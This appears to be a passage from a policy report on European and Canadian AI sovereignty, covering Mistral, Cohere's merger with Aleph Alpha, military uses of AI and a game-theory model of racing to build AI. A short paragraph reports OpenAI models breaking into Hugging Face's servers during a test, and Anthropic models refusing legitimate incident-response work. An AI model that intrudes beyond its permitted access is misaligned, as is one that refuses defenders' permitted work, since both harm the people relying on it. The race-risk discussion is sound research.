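| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | Public, with a paid licence for companies that host models |

Mistral returned to openness for its flagship with Large 3, but its terms still vary by model. rgb.ir's *What Mistral AI builds* lists Small 4 and the small Ministral 3 models as Apache, a speech model as non-commercial, and the code-completion model Codestral as having no public weights.

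The licence for Large 4 lets anyone use, change and pass on the model, and a company can build it into a product it sells. But a company that runs a "model as a service" business, directly or through an affiliate, needs a separate licence for any commercial use, according to KIberblick. Moonshot's equivalent rule for Kimi K3 starts at $20 million of revenue, while Mistral's has no minimum and so also covers small European hosts. The line between such a business and an ordinary product is vague, because the licence does not define when a product's users have "meaningful control over the inputs". Mistral now needs customers for its own data centres, which probably explains why it no longer wants other hosts to sell its best model without paying it.

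Mistral has come to depend more on manufacturers and public money for its funding. It raised €600 million in June 2024. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion, and ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, supplied €1.3 billion of that for a stake of about 11%. A year later Samsung Electronics led a €3 billion round at a valuation of more than €21 billion, with two co-leads, the American firm PSG Equity and the Scaleup Europe Fund, which the Swedish investment firm EQT manages. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*, the European Commission set up the fund, of roughly €5 billion, so that large technology companies would not have to raise money abroad.

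In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Mistral's annualised revenue (a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve) had passed $400 million, up from about $20 million a year earlier. Mensch expected revenue of more than €1 billion for 2026. Anthropic's annualised revenue that February was $14 billion. Mistral says it works with more than 125 large organisations, including Airbus, ASML and HSBC, and it has an agreement with the French armed forces.

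Mistral approved its first data-centre project in April 2025 and received its first racks of Nvidia chips that July, according to a company timeline. The site, at Bruyères-le-Châtel south of Paris, was designed for 18,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips and has been used to train models since early 2026. Mistral planned to open a second site, with 10 megawatts for inference, at nearby Les Ulis in the third quarter of 2026. A third is to follow in Borlänge, Sweden, through 2027. Mistral's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026) gives a target of up to 1 gigawatt for 2030.

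That target is far beyond Mistral's own means. A gigawatt would power half a million chips at about 2 kilowatts each. At about $40,000 per chip, they would cost $20 billion, before buildings, servers and networks. Mistral is therefore asking customers to commit in advance by buying "European Compute Units", which give them several years' access to capacity that Mistral is building. TechCentral.ie names ASML, the shipping group CMA CGM and the French state investor Caisse des Dépôts among the participants.

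Microsoft is another such customer. In July 2026 Microsoft and Mistral (2026) announced that Microsoft would use part of Mistral's European capacity, which reverses their earlier relationship. In *Microsoft and Mistral Expand Ties. Sovereignty, or Just Optionality?*, Patience (2026) values the agreement at several billion dollars and points out that Microsoft presented Mistral as one option among several, not as its default sovereign choice. The contract makes it easier for Mistral to finance data centres, but an American company will use some of the resulting European capacity for its own cloud services.

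### Applying the test to Mistral

| Layer | Mistral's position | If foreigners stopped cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | All from Nvidia | Existing chips run for some years, with no expansion |
| Data centre and energy | Own sites in France, mostly nuclear power | Little immediate change |
| Weights | Developed in-house, flagship public | No change |
| Data | Customers can keep theirs; training data unpublished | Mistral could train again, but outsiders could not |
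| Capital and ownership | French founders, many foreign investors | Current work continues, expansion slows |
| Law | French company under EU law | Depends on which company hosts the model |

Chips are the weakest layer. European developers have no supplier outside the United States that can provide chips comparable to Nvidia's in large quantities. Nvidia is a shareholder in Mistral, but it has to obey American law, so its stake would not help if the US government refused an export licence. That risk is fairly low today because US chip rules have been lenient towards France, but the June order showed that allies cannot count on an exemption.

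Samsung and ASML, both Mistral shareholders, are essential to making chips, but neither can replace Nvidia. Samsung makes high-bandwidth memory and runs chip factories, so it might one day help produce a European chip design. No such design is close to competing with Nvidia's for training.

Mistral offers the most sovereignty through its open weights. Once someone has downloaded Large 4, neither Mistral nor any government can withdraw it, as Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, often points out. According to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026), a compressed version runs on four Nvidia B200 or B300 chips. At $40,000 each, the chips would cost $160,000, which a hospital group or a ministry could afford, but a small town council could not and would have to rent access from a hosting company. If an American company bought Mistral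 and raised its prices, the hospital group could keep running its copy without paying the new owner, but a French hosting company would need the new owner's permission to serve the council.

The data layer is harder to judge. An organisation that runs the model itself keeps control of everything its users type. But the European Open Source AI Index (2026) found no training code or data description for Large 3, so a government could not check what the model was trained on or rebuild it without Mistral's help.

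Mistral's foreign ownership is less worrying than it looks. The investors in the September round include Samsung, Nvidia, BlackRock and the American venture firms Andreessen Horowitz, Lightspeed and General Catalyst, but also European investors such as ASML, BNP Paribas, the French public investment bank Bpifrance and the state of Luxembourg. The round raised €3 billion at a €21 billion valuation, which gives new investors about 14% of the company between them, not enough for control. Mistral named the investors without giving their shares or voting rights, so the total foreign stake can't be worked out from the list.

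The French government can review a non-EU investor's purchase of more than 25% of the votes in an unlisted company with sensitive technology such as AI. SecNumCloud, the state's strictest certificate for cloud services, limits non-European owners to 24% individually and 39% together. Mistral could be safe from a hostile takeover under the first rule and still have too much non-European ownership to qualify for the certificate. Foreign investors also have influence without many votes, because a company that needs billions more every year or two has to keep them willing to invest.

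On the legal layer, whether a model counts as sovereign can depend on where the customer gets it. Mistral promised a European deployment of Large 4 that it operates itself under European law, without relying on other digital service providers. Customers can also use the model through Microsoft's cloud, where American law applies. Europe Alternatives' undated profile, *Mistral AI*, lists Google Cloud in Ireland as the default host for Mistral's services, though this may predate Mistral's own data centres. Buyers who care about jurisdiction need to check the contract and the list of subcontractors.

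Mistral is also subject to the EU AI Act, which exempts developers of models with a free and open licence from some documentation duties. Large 3's Apache licence qualifies, but Large 4's probably does not, because it restricts hosting companies. The Act also presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of such models, even open ones, must test for dangers and report serious incidents. The rough estimate for Large 4 given earlier was 6 × 10²⁴, below the threshold. But *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that training took about two months. If 3,800 chips sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second throughout, the total would be 2 × 10²⁵, twice the threshold. Mistral signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025, so it had already accepted most of these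 duties in principle.

### Reaching the frontier or selling control

Mistral's Arthur Mensch told French radio in October 2026 that the company was only "a few months" from catching the American leaders, according to Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026). He also argues that Mistral gets more from its money than other developers do. In a statement quoted by Dotson (2026) in *Mistral releases open weights for Mistral Large 4*, he said that other developers had raised hundreds of billions of dollars, while Mistral had raised about $6 billion in three years.

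Mensch's comparison fairly reflects the size of the gap. OpenAI raised $40 billion in a single round in March 2025, and Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026. xAI, a closer match because it was founded a month before Mistral, raised $20 billion in January 2026. All three rounds were sales of shares, like Mistral's, and the figures exclude loans and the data centres that partners pay for.

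A budget of $6 billion has been enough to compete at the frontier before. Anthropic had raised a little over $7 billion by early 2024, three years after its founding, and its Claude 3 Opus was then among the best models in the world. But the largest training runs have since grown roughly fourfold a year, so the same budget would now leave a developer much further behind the leaders.

Large 4 shows what Mistral can do with limited resources. Stock says it was trained on a 10-megawatt cluster, which is plausible, since 3,800 chips at about 2 kilowatts each would use 7.6 megawatts. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour per chip, two months of training would cost about $16 million, though this figure, like the one for DeepSeek's V3, covers only the final run. A large budget does not guarantee a good coding model. Meta's Muse Spark Open scored only 6% in Mistral's own Terminal-Bench chart,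 far below Large 4.

Large 4 trails the leading models in general ability, scoring 26 on the Intelligence Index against their 58 or 59. It also scored below the best Chinese open models. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) concludes that Large 4 was the strongest open-weight model from outside China but "mid-pack overall", and notes that several of its best results come from Mistral or from tests that Mistral commissioned.

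The compute figures make Mensch's "few months" hard to believe. Even at 2 × 10²⁵ operations, Large 4 used a twenty-fifth of the estimated compute of Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. By the simple formula used earlier for China, that gap means a lag of about 14 months. Mistral could train a much bigger model next time, but a run the size of Grok 4's would occupy all 18,000 chips at Bruyères-le-Châtel for nearly 11 months. Followers often catch up faster than the formula implies, so Mistral may well do so in a field such as coding. To catch up generally, it would have to grow its compute faster than companies that raise several times as much money.

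The alternative is to serve customers who will accept a somewhat weaker model in return for control. Le Monde Informatique's *Mistral a-t-il déjà perdu ou compris où se repositionner ?* suggests that Mistral, clearly behind in large models, may find its market this way. There is demand for this. Stock says that "business continuity" is the most common request from customers in finance, manufacturing and healthcare. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the June cut-off showed that customers have reason to worry about continuity.

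Control over a model can also matter when nobody cuts off access. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers during a test. Nolan reports that Hugging Face's staff tried to respond with Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work because it resembled hacking. The staff were able to continue after switching to an open model.

The open model came from Z.ai, in Beijing. This is awkward for Mistral because anyone who only wants weights that nobody can withdraw can choose a Chinese model, often a better or cheaper one. KIberblick reports that an average task on the Intelligence Index costs $2.06 with Large 4 and $0.60 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Stock replies that a Chinese model might be altered to leak a company's secrets, and that Beijing could restrict future models. There is no public evidence of such tampering, but China's draft export rules make restrictions a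 reasonable concern. Customers who distrust Chinese models can also choose Amazon's Ergo.

Mistral can't sustain its business on open weights alone. It can offer European banks and ministries hosting by a European company, engineers who adapt the model to their work, and a next version that neither the US nor the Chinese government can withhold, a combination that is hard to get elsewhere. Its model must still be close enough to the best that customers don't give up too much by choosing it, so Mistral has to keep training large models. It will probably do better by staying about a year behind the leading models and serving paying customers than by spending everything on a race with OpenAI.

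## Canada's case: Cohere and its merger with Aleph Alpha

Cohere and Mistral both offer customers control over the AI they use, and they sell to much the same customers, but governments have been more directly involved in Cohere. In October 2026, the Canadian government agreed to buy up to C$1.6 billion (about US$1.1 billion) of Cohere's shares while the company was still waiting for approval to merge with Aleph Alpha, a German rival.

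### Famous researchers and few large companies

Geoffrey Hinton moved to the University of Toronto in 1987 and worked on neural networks for years when most of the field thought they were a dead end. In 2004 CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that gets much of its money from the government, began funding a group around Hinton that included Yoshua Bengio in Montreal. Richard Sutton, who had done much of the founding work on reinforcement learning while in the United States, moved to the University of Alberta in Edmonton in 2003. In 2012 Hinton and two students won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, which started the current boom. Google bought their three-person company within months, and one of the students, Ilya Sutskever, later co-founded OpenAI.

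In March 2017 Canada adopted what most accounts call the first national AI strategy. It succeeded as a research policy. It paid for professorships and for institutes in Toronto, Montreal and Edmonton, and foreign companies such as Google, Facebook and Samsung opened laboratories nearby. But those companies hired many of the graduates and owned what the graduates invented. Montreal's Element AI, which Bengio co-founded in 2016, raised about US$257 million and then sold itself to the American company ServiceNow in 2020, reportedly for less than it had raised.

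Canada has about 41 million people and much less money for late-stage start-ups than the United States. Its researchers can also move to California without switching languages. The federal government was slow to fund anything besides research.

| Date | Sum (C$) | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | 125 million | Research posts and the three institutes |
| April 2021 | 443.8 million over ten years | More of the same, plus 125 million to bring research to market |
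| April 2024 | 2.4 billion | 2 billion for compute; the rest for business adoption, retraining and a safety institute |
| November 2025 | 925.6 million over five years | Public computing infrastructure, mostly with money set aside earlier |
| June 2026 | About 500 million | A fund to buy stakes in promising companies |
| October 2026 | Up to 1.6 billion | Shares in Cohere |

In December 2024 the government divided the C$2 billion for compute into up to C$1 billion for public supercomputers, C$700 million for commercial data centres and C$300 million to help smaller users pay for computing time. Cohere got the first award from the commercial part, up to C$240 million, to buy capacity in a new Ontario data centre run by CoreWeave, an American company, using Nvidia chips. The award gave Cohere more compute in Canada, but CoreWeave controlled the machines.

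Prime Minister Mark Carney appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first AI minister in May 2025. That August, Ottawa and Cohere signed a memorandum on using AI in public services. The Government of Canada's *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence* (2025) presents the agreement as a way to protect digital sovereignty. Soon afterwards, the industry minister, Mélanie Joly, promised to make Cohere "a Canadian champion", and the strategy of summer 2026 confirmed that the government would take stakes in AI companies. *Why Canada invested in Cohere* (Soltys, 2026) reports that Solomon's main reason for taking stakes is to keep the companies from leaving. Taalas and Tenstorrent, two AI chip designers with Canadian roots, are recent examples of companies that foreigners bought or that moved to the United States.

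### What Cohere sells

Aidan Gomez, Nick Frosst and Ivan Zhang founded Cohere in 2019. Gomez had co-written the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Cohere sells access to its Command language models, a workplace assistant called North, and smaller models for translation, speech and reading documents, but it has no mass-market chatbot. Customers can use its products through Cohere's interface, in an isolated part of a cloud, or on their own machines.

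Cohere's search tools matter more to this business than their modest fame suggests. Suppose a bank employee asks whether a customer may repay a mortgage early. The answer is in the bank's own documents, which Command has never seen. Cohere's Embed model has already turned each passage in those documents into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. It does the same with the question, and the software compares the two:

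similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|),

where q is the question's vector and d is the passage's. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and unrelated ones score close to 0. The bank has to compute the passages' vectors only once, so the search is fast even with millions of them. It is also crude, because a single vector has to stand for everything in a passage. A second model, Rerank, therefore reads the question together with each of the best hundred or so passages and scores them again. That is more accurate but would take far too long for the whole archive. Command then writes an answer from the top few.

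A model that gets its facts this way needs to store fewer of them, so a fairly small model can be enough. This is the best commercial argument for a company behind the frontier. It is less persuasive for the software agents that customers increasingly want, because agents have to plan and correct themselves over many steps.

Small models also suit private deployment. Command A, from March 2025, has 111 billion weights, and Cohere advertised that it could run on two Nvidia chips. Command A+ has 218 billion weights, which would take up about 109 gigabytes at 4 bits each and so would also fit on two Nvidia H100s. Two H100s would cost roughly US$60,000, compared with US$540,000 for the 18 that Kimi K3.1 Pro needs. Cohere has not disclosed how much compute it used to train Command A+. If the model was trained on 400 tokens for each of the 25 billion weights it uses at a time, the usual formula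 gives 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations, about half of what DeepSeek used for V3 in 2024.

Cohere has published the weights of its main models since March 2024, but under a licence that forbids commercial use. A researcher could download Command A and modify it, while a bank had to buy a licence even to use it internally. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 is less restrictive on that point. In September 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal* (Deutscher, 2026) called the Command models open source. That is wrong for Command A, and it could be right for Command A+ only if Cohere has dropped the non-commercial condition. The clearer change in 2026 is that Command A+ uses about a ninth of its weights on every token, whereas Command A used all of them.

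The licence also affects sovereignty. A ministry that runs a Cohere model on its own servers keeps the model file, but with an annual licence it could lose the right to use the model. It would want a permanent licence, or at least one that stays valid if Cohere is sold.

Deutscher puts Cohere's 2025 revenue at US$240 million. Other reports give the same number as annual recurring revenue, which projects current subscriptions over a year and so exceeds what a growing company has earned. Dina (2026), in *‘Frontier fatalism’: Cohere Series E targets C$7bn at a C$35.7bn value*, reports that recurring revenue grew by more than 165% in the year to September 2026. If it reached US$240 million only at the end of 2025, growth at about that rate would put it below US$640 million in September. Cohere also says that its customer count rose twentyfold in a year to 300, including the banks RBC and TD,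 Fujitsu and Bell Canada. That implies only 15 customers a year earlier, which seems too few for a company with its revenue, so it may be counting only certain kinds of contract.

### The merger

The Canadian and German governments announced a digital alliance in December 2025, covering computing capacity and skilled workers among other things, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany deepen their collaboration on advanced technologies* (2025). They added a Sovereign Technology Alliance in February 2026. On 24 April 2026, Cohere and Aleph Alpha announced their plan to merge, and Solomon and his German counterpart, Karsten Wildberger, attended and praised it.

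Cohere is in effect buying Aleph Alpha, the smaller company, though the two call the deal a merger. Cohere's shareholders are to get about 90% of the combined company and Aleph Alpha's about 10%, according to Mukherjee and Pasquini, who cite the German newspaper Handelsblatt. The combined company is reportedly valued at US$20 billion (about C$27 billion), so Aleph Alpha's share would be worth about US$2 billion. That is a high price for a company that, according to *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026) on the Chinese financial site 中财网, had raised about US$126 million in venture funding and had revenue below €1 million in 2023.

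Cohere is probably paying mainly for access to Europe. Heise's *AI Collaboration* reports that Gomez values Aleph Alpha's small models, its experience with European languages and its contacts with public authorities. Aleph Alpha still trains models. In October it presented Kolibri, a language model for public administration and industry, according to Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Aleph Alpha* (2026). The combined company will have to decide whether to keep two families of models or retire one.

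Heise doubts that the deal would have happened without Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl and part of Aleph Alpha. Schwarz promised €500 million (about US$600 million or C$800 million at April's exchange rate). Schwarz Digits' *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026) calls this "structured financing", which can include loans and conditional payments as well as ordinary shares. Schwarz's cloud business is also to supply computing power, and the group is building a German data centre with room for 100,000 AI chips. Schwarz may therefore get some of its investment back as fees for computing power.

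The companies signed the final agreement on 16 September. Cohere says the combined business will have more than 1,000 employees, with Aleph Alpha's Heidelberg office as a research centre. One of Aleph Alpha's chief executives, Ilhan Scheer, is to become chief operating officer, and its co-founder Samuel Weinbach is to lead research, according to BetaKit's *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (2026). The companies expected to complete the deal by the end of the year, subject to regulatory approval. A German report of 26 November still treated the deal as agreed but not completed, though some newspapers already write as if it were complete.

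According to that report, the German government also plans to buy a stake for one euro, with extensive special rights. This is part of what Cohere (2026) meant in September by "governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty". Knauth (2026), in *Deutsch-kanadische Kooperation*, quotes the digital ministry as saying that Cohere commits to securing jobs, research and investment in Germany. The ministry is also considering a larger stake.

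Lawyers call a holding like this a golden share when it carries powers out of proportion to its price, such as a veto over a sale. Germany has not published what rights it would have, so it is unclear whether they include a veto. European courts have struck down many golden shares as barriers to investment, though they accept some that protect public security.

### Ottawa's stake

On 29 October Cohere announced the first part of a funding round with a target of C$7 billion (US$5 billion). Schwarz is leading the round, and the other investors include Nvidia, Bell Ventures and Prosperity7, a fund owned by the Saudi oil company Aramco. Cohere has not said how much it has secured, but its finance chief told Bloomberg that it was most of the target. The advertised valuation of C$35.7 billion (about US$25.5 billion) includes the full C$7 billion. Bloomberg puts the valuation without the new money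 at US$20.5 billion, nearly three times Cohere's US$7 billion valuation in September 2025.

The federal government is to contribute up to C$1.6 billion (US$1.14 billion). At the advertised valuation, that would buy about 4.5% of the company. Trinh (2026), in *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI*, describes the purchase as done, but the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026) calls it planned and says that the money will come in stages. In return, Cohere promises to:

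- keep its Canadian incorporation and headquarters
- create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada by 2030
- commit at least C$1.7 billion (US$1.2 billion) to additional computing infrastructure in Canada by 2030
- invest in Canadian research partnerships and keep working with the country's AI safety institute

Paying in stages gives Ottawa leverage over Cohere, since it can presumably withhold an instalment if the jobs don't appear. That leverage weakens after the last payment unless the contract has penalties, and nobody outside the deal knows whether it does. McIntyre (2026) reports in *Conservatives challenge Ottawa to justify its $1.6B Cohere investment* that the state corporation that negotiated the deal declined to disclose the terms.

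The US$1.2 billion promised for computing is a large sum for Canada but small for the industry. At the US$40 billion per gigawatt assumed earlier, it would pay for about 30 megawatts, less than the capacity of Mistral's first site. That would power around 15,000 chips, which would take 13 months to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's.

Critics object to the investment for different reasons. Adam Chambers, a Conservative member of parliament, told The Logic that good terms should have attracted private money, and pointed to Canada's large pension funds. His colleague Leslyn Lewis asked what would happen if someone bought the company. In a remark quoted by Soltys, Lucy Hargreaves of Build Canada, a group that campaigns for economic growth, objects that the government will own and finance companies that it also buys from and regulates. The government will find this objection the hardest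 to answer, because an official who has to decide whether Cohere mishandled data, or whether a ministry should buy from a competitor, will know that a penalty or a lost contract reduces the value of a public investment. BetaKit's *Why Canada’s Cohere stake has struck a nerve* (2026) describes the investment as probably the largest federal purchase of shares in a single private technology company, and Solomon has said there will be more.

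### Whether either country would control the company

A US order like the one that cut foreigners off from Claude in June would not stop Cohere's models, because Cohere owns them. A Canadian hospital that runs one on its own servers could keep using it. But the hospital is protected because it has a copy of the weights and the right to use them, and Ottawa could have bought both through an ordinary contract without buying any shares.

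If Washington restricted chips instead, joint ownership would hardly help. Neither country has an AI chipmaker that rivals Nvidia, and the factory that TSMC and its partners are building in Dresden will make older types of chip. Nvidia's stake in Cohere would help no more than its stake in Mistral. Germany has some leverage because ASML's most advanced machines depend on mirrors from the German company Zeiss. But using this leverage would threaten the supply chain that Germany's own industry relies on, so it is more useful as a deterrent.

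A foreign takeover is less of a danger than participants in the debate suggest, because Canada's investment law already lets the government block one on national security grounds, whether or not the government owns shares. The law can't stop a company's best researchers from gradually moving abroad while its registered office stays in Toronto. The jobs promise offers some protection against that, but a thousand technical jobs could just as easily be in sales engineering as in model training.

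The hardest case is a disagreement between the owners. If chips were short, Cohere might have to choose between serving a German ministry and training a model that Canada wants. Each government has a promise of investment at home, and no published rule sets which takes priority. With copies of the weights in both countries, either could keep the current model running after a quarrel. Building the next one would be much harder, since the company will do research on both sides of the Atlantic, and special rights that can stop it from leaving can't make it develop new models. Each country would therefore have fairly secure control of the current model but only shared influence over its successor.

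### Cohere beside Mistral

| | Cohere | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Latest funding round | C$7 billion target (US$5 billion), partly closed in October 2026 | €3 billion (C$4.8 billion), September 2026 |
| Valuation with new money | C$35.7 billion, if the round fills | More than €21 billion (C$33.7 billion) |
| Revenue | Probably below US$640 million a year in September 2026 | More than €1 billion expected for 2026 |
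| Openness | Weights public; older models non-commercial only | Weights of Large 4 public; hosts need a paid licence |
| Customers | Banks, telecoms and governments; no mass-market chatbot | Banks, industry and the French armed forces; also a public chatbot |
| State role | Canada buying shares directly; Germany planning a €1 stake with special rights | French and European public funds among many investors |

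Investors value Cohere and Mistral about equally, although Mistral probably has considerably more revenue. They may expect Cohere to grow faster, or they may be counting on two governments to keep buying from it. The companies' revenue figures also measure slightly different things.

### The case for pooling

Fortune (2026) describes the merger as part of a wider movement among "middle powers", countries such as Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea that want an alternative to American and Chinese systems. According to The Star's *Canadian AI startup Cohere buys Germany's Aleph Alpha to expand in Europe* (2026), Wildberger said that they needed to take a different path from the United States, through partnerships.

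The economic argument is that a model costs the same to train whether one country uses it or ten do, so every additional customer lowers the cost for the others. Canada alone is a small market, and a company that also sells to German ministries can afford a better model for both. Partners can also guarantee each other demand. Solomon told reporters that Canada supports its champions with government contracts, and the European market for such contracts is much bigger.

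By the simple formula used earlier for China, a developer that doubles its compute shortens its lag by about three months. A merger of equals could bring a gain of that size, but Aleph Alpha is much smaller than Cohere, so Cohere gains customers from it more than compute. Even if Cohere also pooled resources with Mistral, the total would be small by American standards. Cohere's full funding round and everything Mistral has raised come to about US$11 billion, while OpenAI was seeking at least US$30 billion in one round.

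National promises also reduce the savings, because a company that must create jobs in Canada and protect them in Germany can't put everything where it works best. Airbus also began with work divided among countries for political reasons, and it eventually matched Boeing, but only after about three decades of public support. Aircraft designs also stay in production far longer than language models stay current.

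The middle powers are not really pooling their resources yet. Germany and Canada back Cohere, France backs Mistral, and the two companies compete for the same European ministries and banks. Instead of backing a developer, a government could download a stronger open-weight model and spend its money on chips and engineers, though it would then depend on foreign developers for the next version. The case for a shared developer depends on how likely it is that both American and Chinese companies will stop publishing good models or attach terms that such governments can't accept. Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed makes that somewhat more likely than it looked a year ago. Paying for a company that stays a year or so behind the leaders is reasonable insurance against that risk, and two countries can fund it more easily than one.

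## Whether this is a race, and what racing does

Funding a developer that stays a year behind the leaders makes sense only if coming first matters less than many American officials think. These officials often call the competition a race, which in the strict sense is a contest where being first brings a lasting advantage and each side speeds up because the other does.

In trade rivalry, being first brings no lasting advantage. Toyota and Volkswagen hurry new cars to market because of each other, but a company that is six months late with an electric model can still sell it. In an arms race, the two sides speed up in response to each other, but there is no finishing line, since each country wants more or better weapons than the other. Being first can even be a disadvantage. When Britain launched the battleship Dreadnought in 1906, it made its own large fleet of older battleships obsolete,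 so Germany could compete from a more equal start.

The United States and China are speeding up partly because of each other. Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development because he thinks a slowdown would help China catch up, according to *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026). But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would be racing one another even if China had no AI industry. Mistral and Cohere are closer to ordinary business rivals, because they mainly sell customers control over their AI and don't need to be first. It is much less clear whether being first in AI brings a lasting advantage.

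### The argument for racing

The usual case for going faster has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A lead in AI lasts.
2. It turns into military and economic power.
3. The rival will not stop.
4. Slowing down is therefore dangerous.

Chinese developers have matched each American advance after about seven months on average. A lasting advantage would require a capability that stops the follower from catching up, and the usual candidate is AI that does AI research. If such a model made the leader progress four times as fast, then in the seven months before the follower had a similar model, the leader would make as much progress as it previously made in 28 months. The follower would then speed up too, so it would still be seven months behind, but the gap in capability would be four times as wide. Whether that advantage could be made to last would depend on how the leader used it. The United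 States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own.

It is also uncertain how quickly a better model makes a country richer. Companies have to reorganise their work around a new technology, which usually takes years. A few months' lead in models could easily matter less than having more companies that know how to use them. Military use has gone further than many people realise.

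### How the four countries use their developers in defence

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Early in 2026 it asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label it a supply-chain risk, a measure meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage American systems. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks and said it kept similar limits. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation.

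The dispute shows how competition can weaken a developer's restrictions. The Pentagon could drop a supplier because others were ready to replace it. A developer that expects this has less reason to refuse.

In June 2025 an unnamed senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations. The official also said that the company appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the Chinese military and its suppliers. Reuters later reported that the state arms maker Norinco had presented a military vehicle that ran on DeepSeek's model and could drive itself at 50 kilometres an hour.

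The procurement records are good evidence that the Chinese military wants DeepSeek's models, but weak evidence that the company cooperates, because anyone can download the weights. Chinese military researchers had earlier built an intelligence tool on Meta's Llama without Meta's help. The claim that DeepSeek willingly supports the military needs other evidence, such as contracts or shared user data, and the official gave Reuters none that outsiders could check.

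In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral. The agreement gives the forces and several public bodies, including the atomic energy commission, access to Mistral's models and engineers. The ministry's AI agency manages it, and the models run on French infrastructure. Since 2025 Mistral has also worked with Helsing, a German maker of military drones and software.

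Less is public about Cohere's work for the Canadian military. In January 2026 the South Korean group Hanwha, which was bidding to build Canada's new submarines, signed a memorandum with Cohere on AI for shipbuilding and naval systems. Hanwha's bid gave it a reason to involve a Canadian company, so the memorandum is weak evidence of how much the navy will rely on Cohere's models. Cohere has also worked with the American data company Palantir to reach Palantir's customers.

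All four countries therefore see military value in their developers. But armed forces buy and test equipment slowly, so a model seven months ahead of its rivals may be out of date before most units receive it. Hacking is the most likely exception, because a newly found flaw is useful only until the target repairs it, and a lead of a few months can determine who finds it first.

### Whether the rival would stop

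Neither Washington nor Beijing has shown interest in stopping. *Trump hails 'very productive' talks with China's Xi* (2026), from Al Jazeera, reports that both leaders had rebuffed calls from inside the American technology industry to slow down. This shows that China will not stop on its own, but not that it would refuse a mutual limit, because Washington has not publicly offered one.

The United States could also slow down somewhat without losing its lead. If it were seven months ahead and paused for three, it would still be about four months ahead, assuming China continued at the same speed. Chinese developers might even slow down, since they would have fewer new American models to learn from. A year-long pause, however, could put China ahead. The argument for racing is therefore a much stronger objection to a long one-sided pause than to a few extra weeks of testing.

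The argument also depends on hurrying being less dangerous than falling behind, a premise its supporters often leave out. If developers hurry by cutting back on safety, winning could be dangerous too.

### The racing model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that danger. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds a very powerful AI first. The winner succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

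Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, whichever team causes it. Here e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In one case, two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.3, and enmity is at its maximum of 1. If the leader chose complete safety, the follower could win by reducing its own safety to just under 0.7. The follower would then have nearly a 70% chance of success, which it prefers to a rival's certain success. The leader therefore has to cut its own safety until overtaking is no longer worthwhile for the follower.

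To draw level with a leader at safety s, the follower has to go down to s − 0.3, so overtaking is worth s − 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). The two are equal when

s = lead / e.

In this model, when the lead is 0.3 and enmity is at its maximum, the leader's safety falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. The follower never overtakes the leader, but its ability to do so is enough to make the leader take the risk. Halving enmity to 0.5 lets the leader keep its safety at 0.6, which reduces the chance of disaster to 40%. Doubling the lead to 0.6 at full enmity has the same effect.

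Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when each team's capability is random. They look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team gains by changing only its own choice. The table applies their formulas to a case where the largest possible difference in capability is worth as much as dropping all precautions.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
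|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Risk is lowest in every row when teams know nothing, because a team that can't tell whether it is ahead has less reason to cut precautions. The average gap between the best two teams shrinks as more teams compete, from a third of the possible difference in capability with two teams to a sixth with five. Doubling that possible difference lowers the risk for two fully informed, hostile teams from 67% to 42%, because cutting precautions then gives a team relatively less advantage.

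### Adding open weights and chip controls

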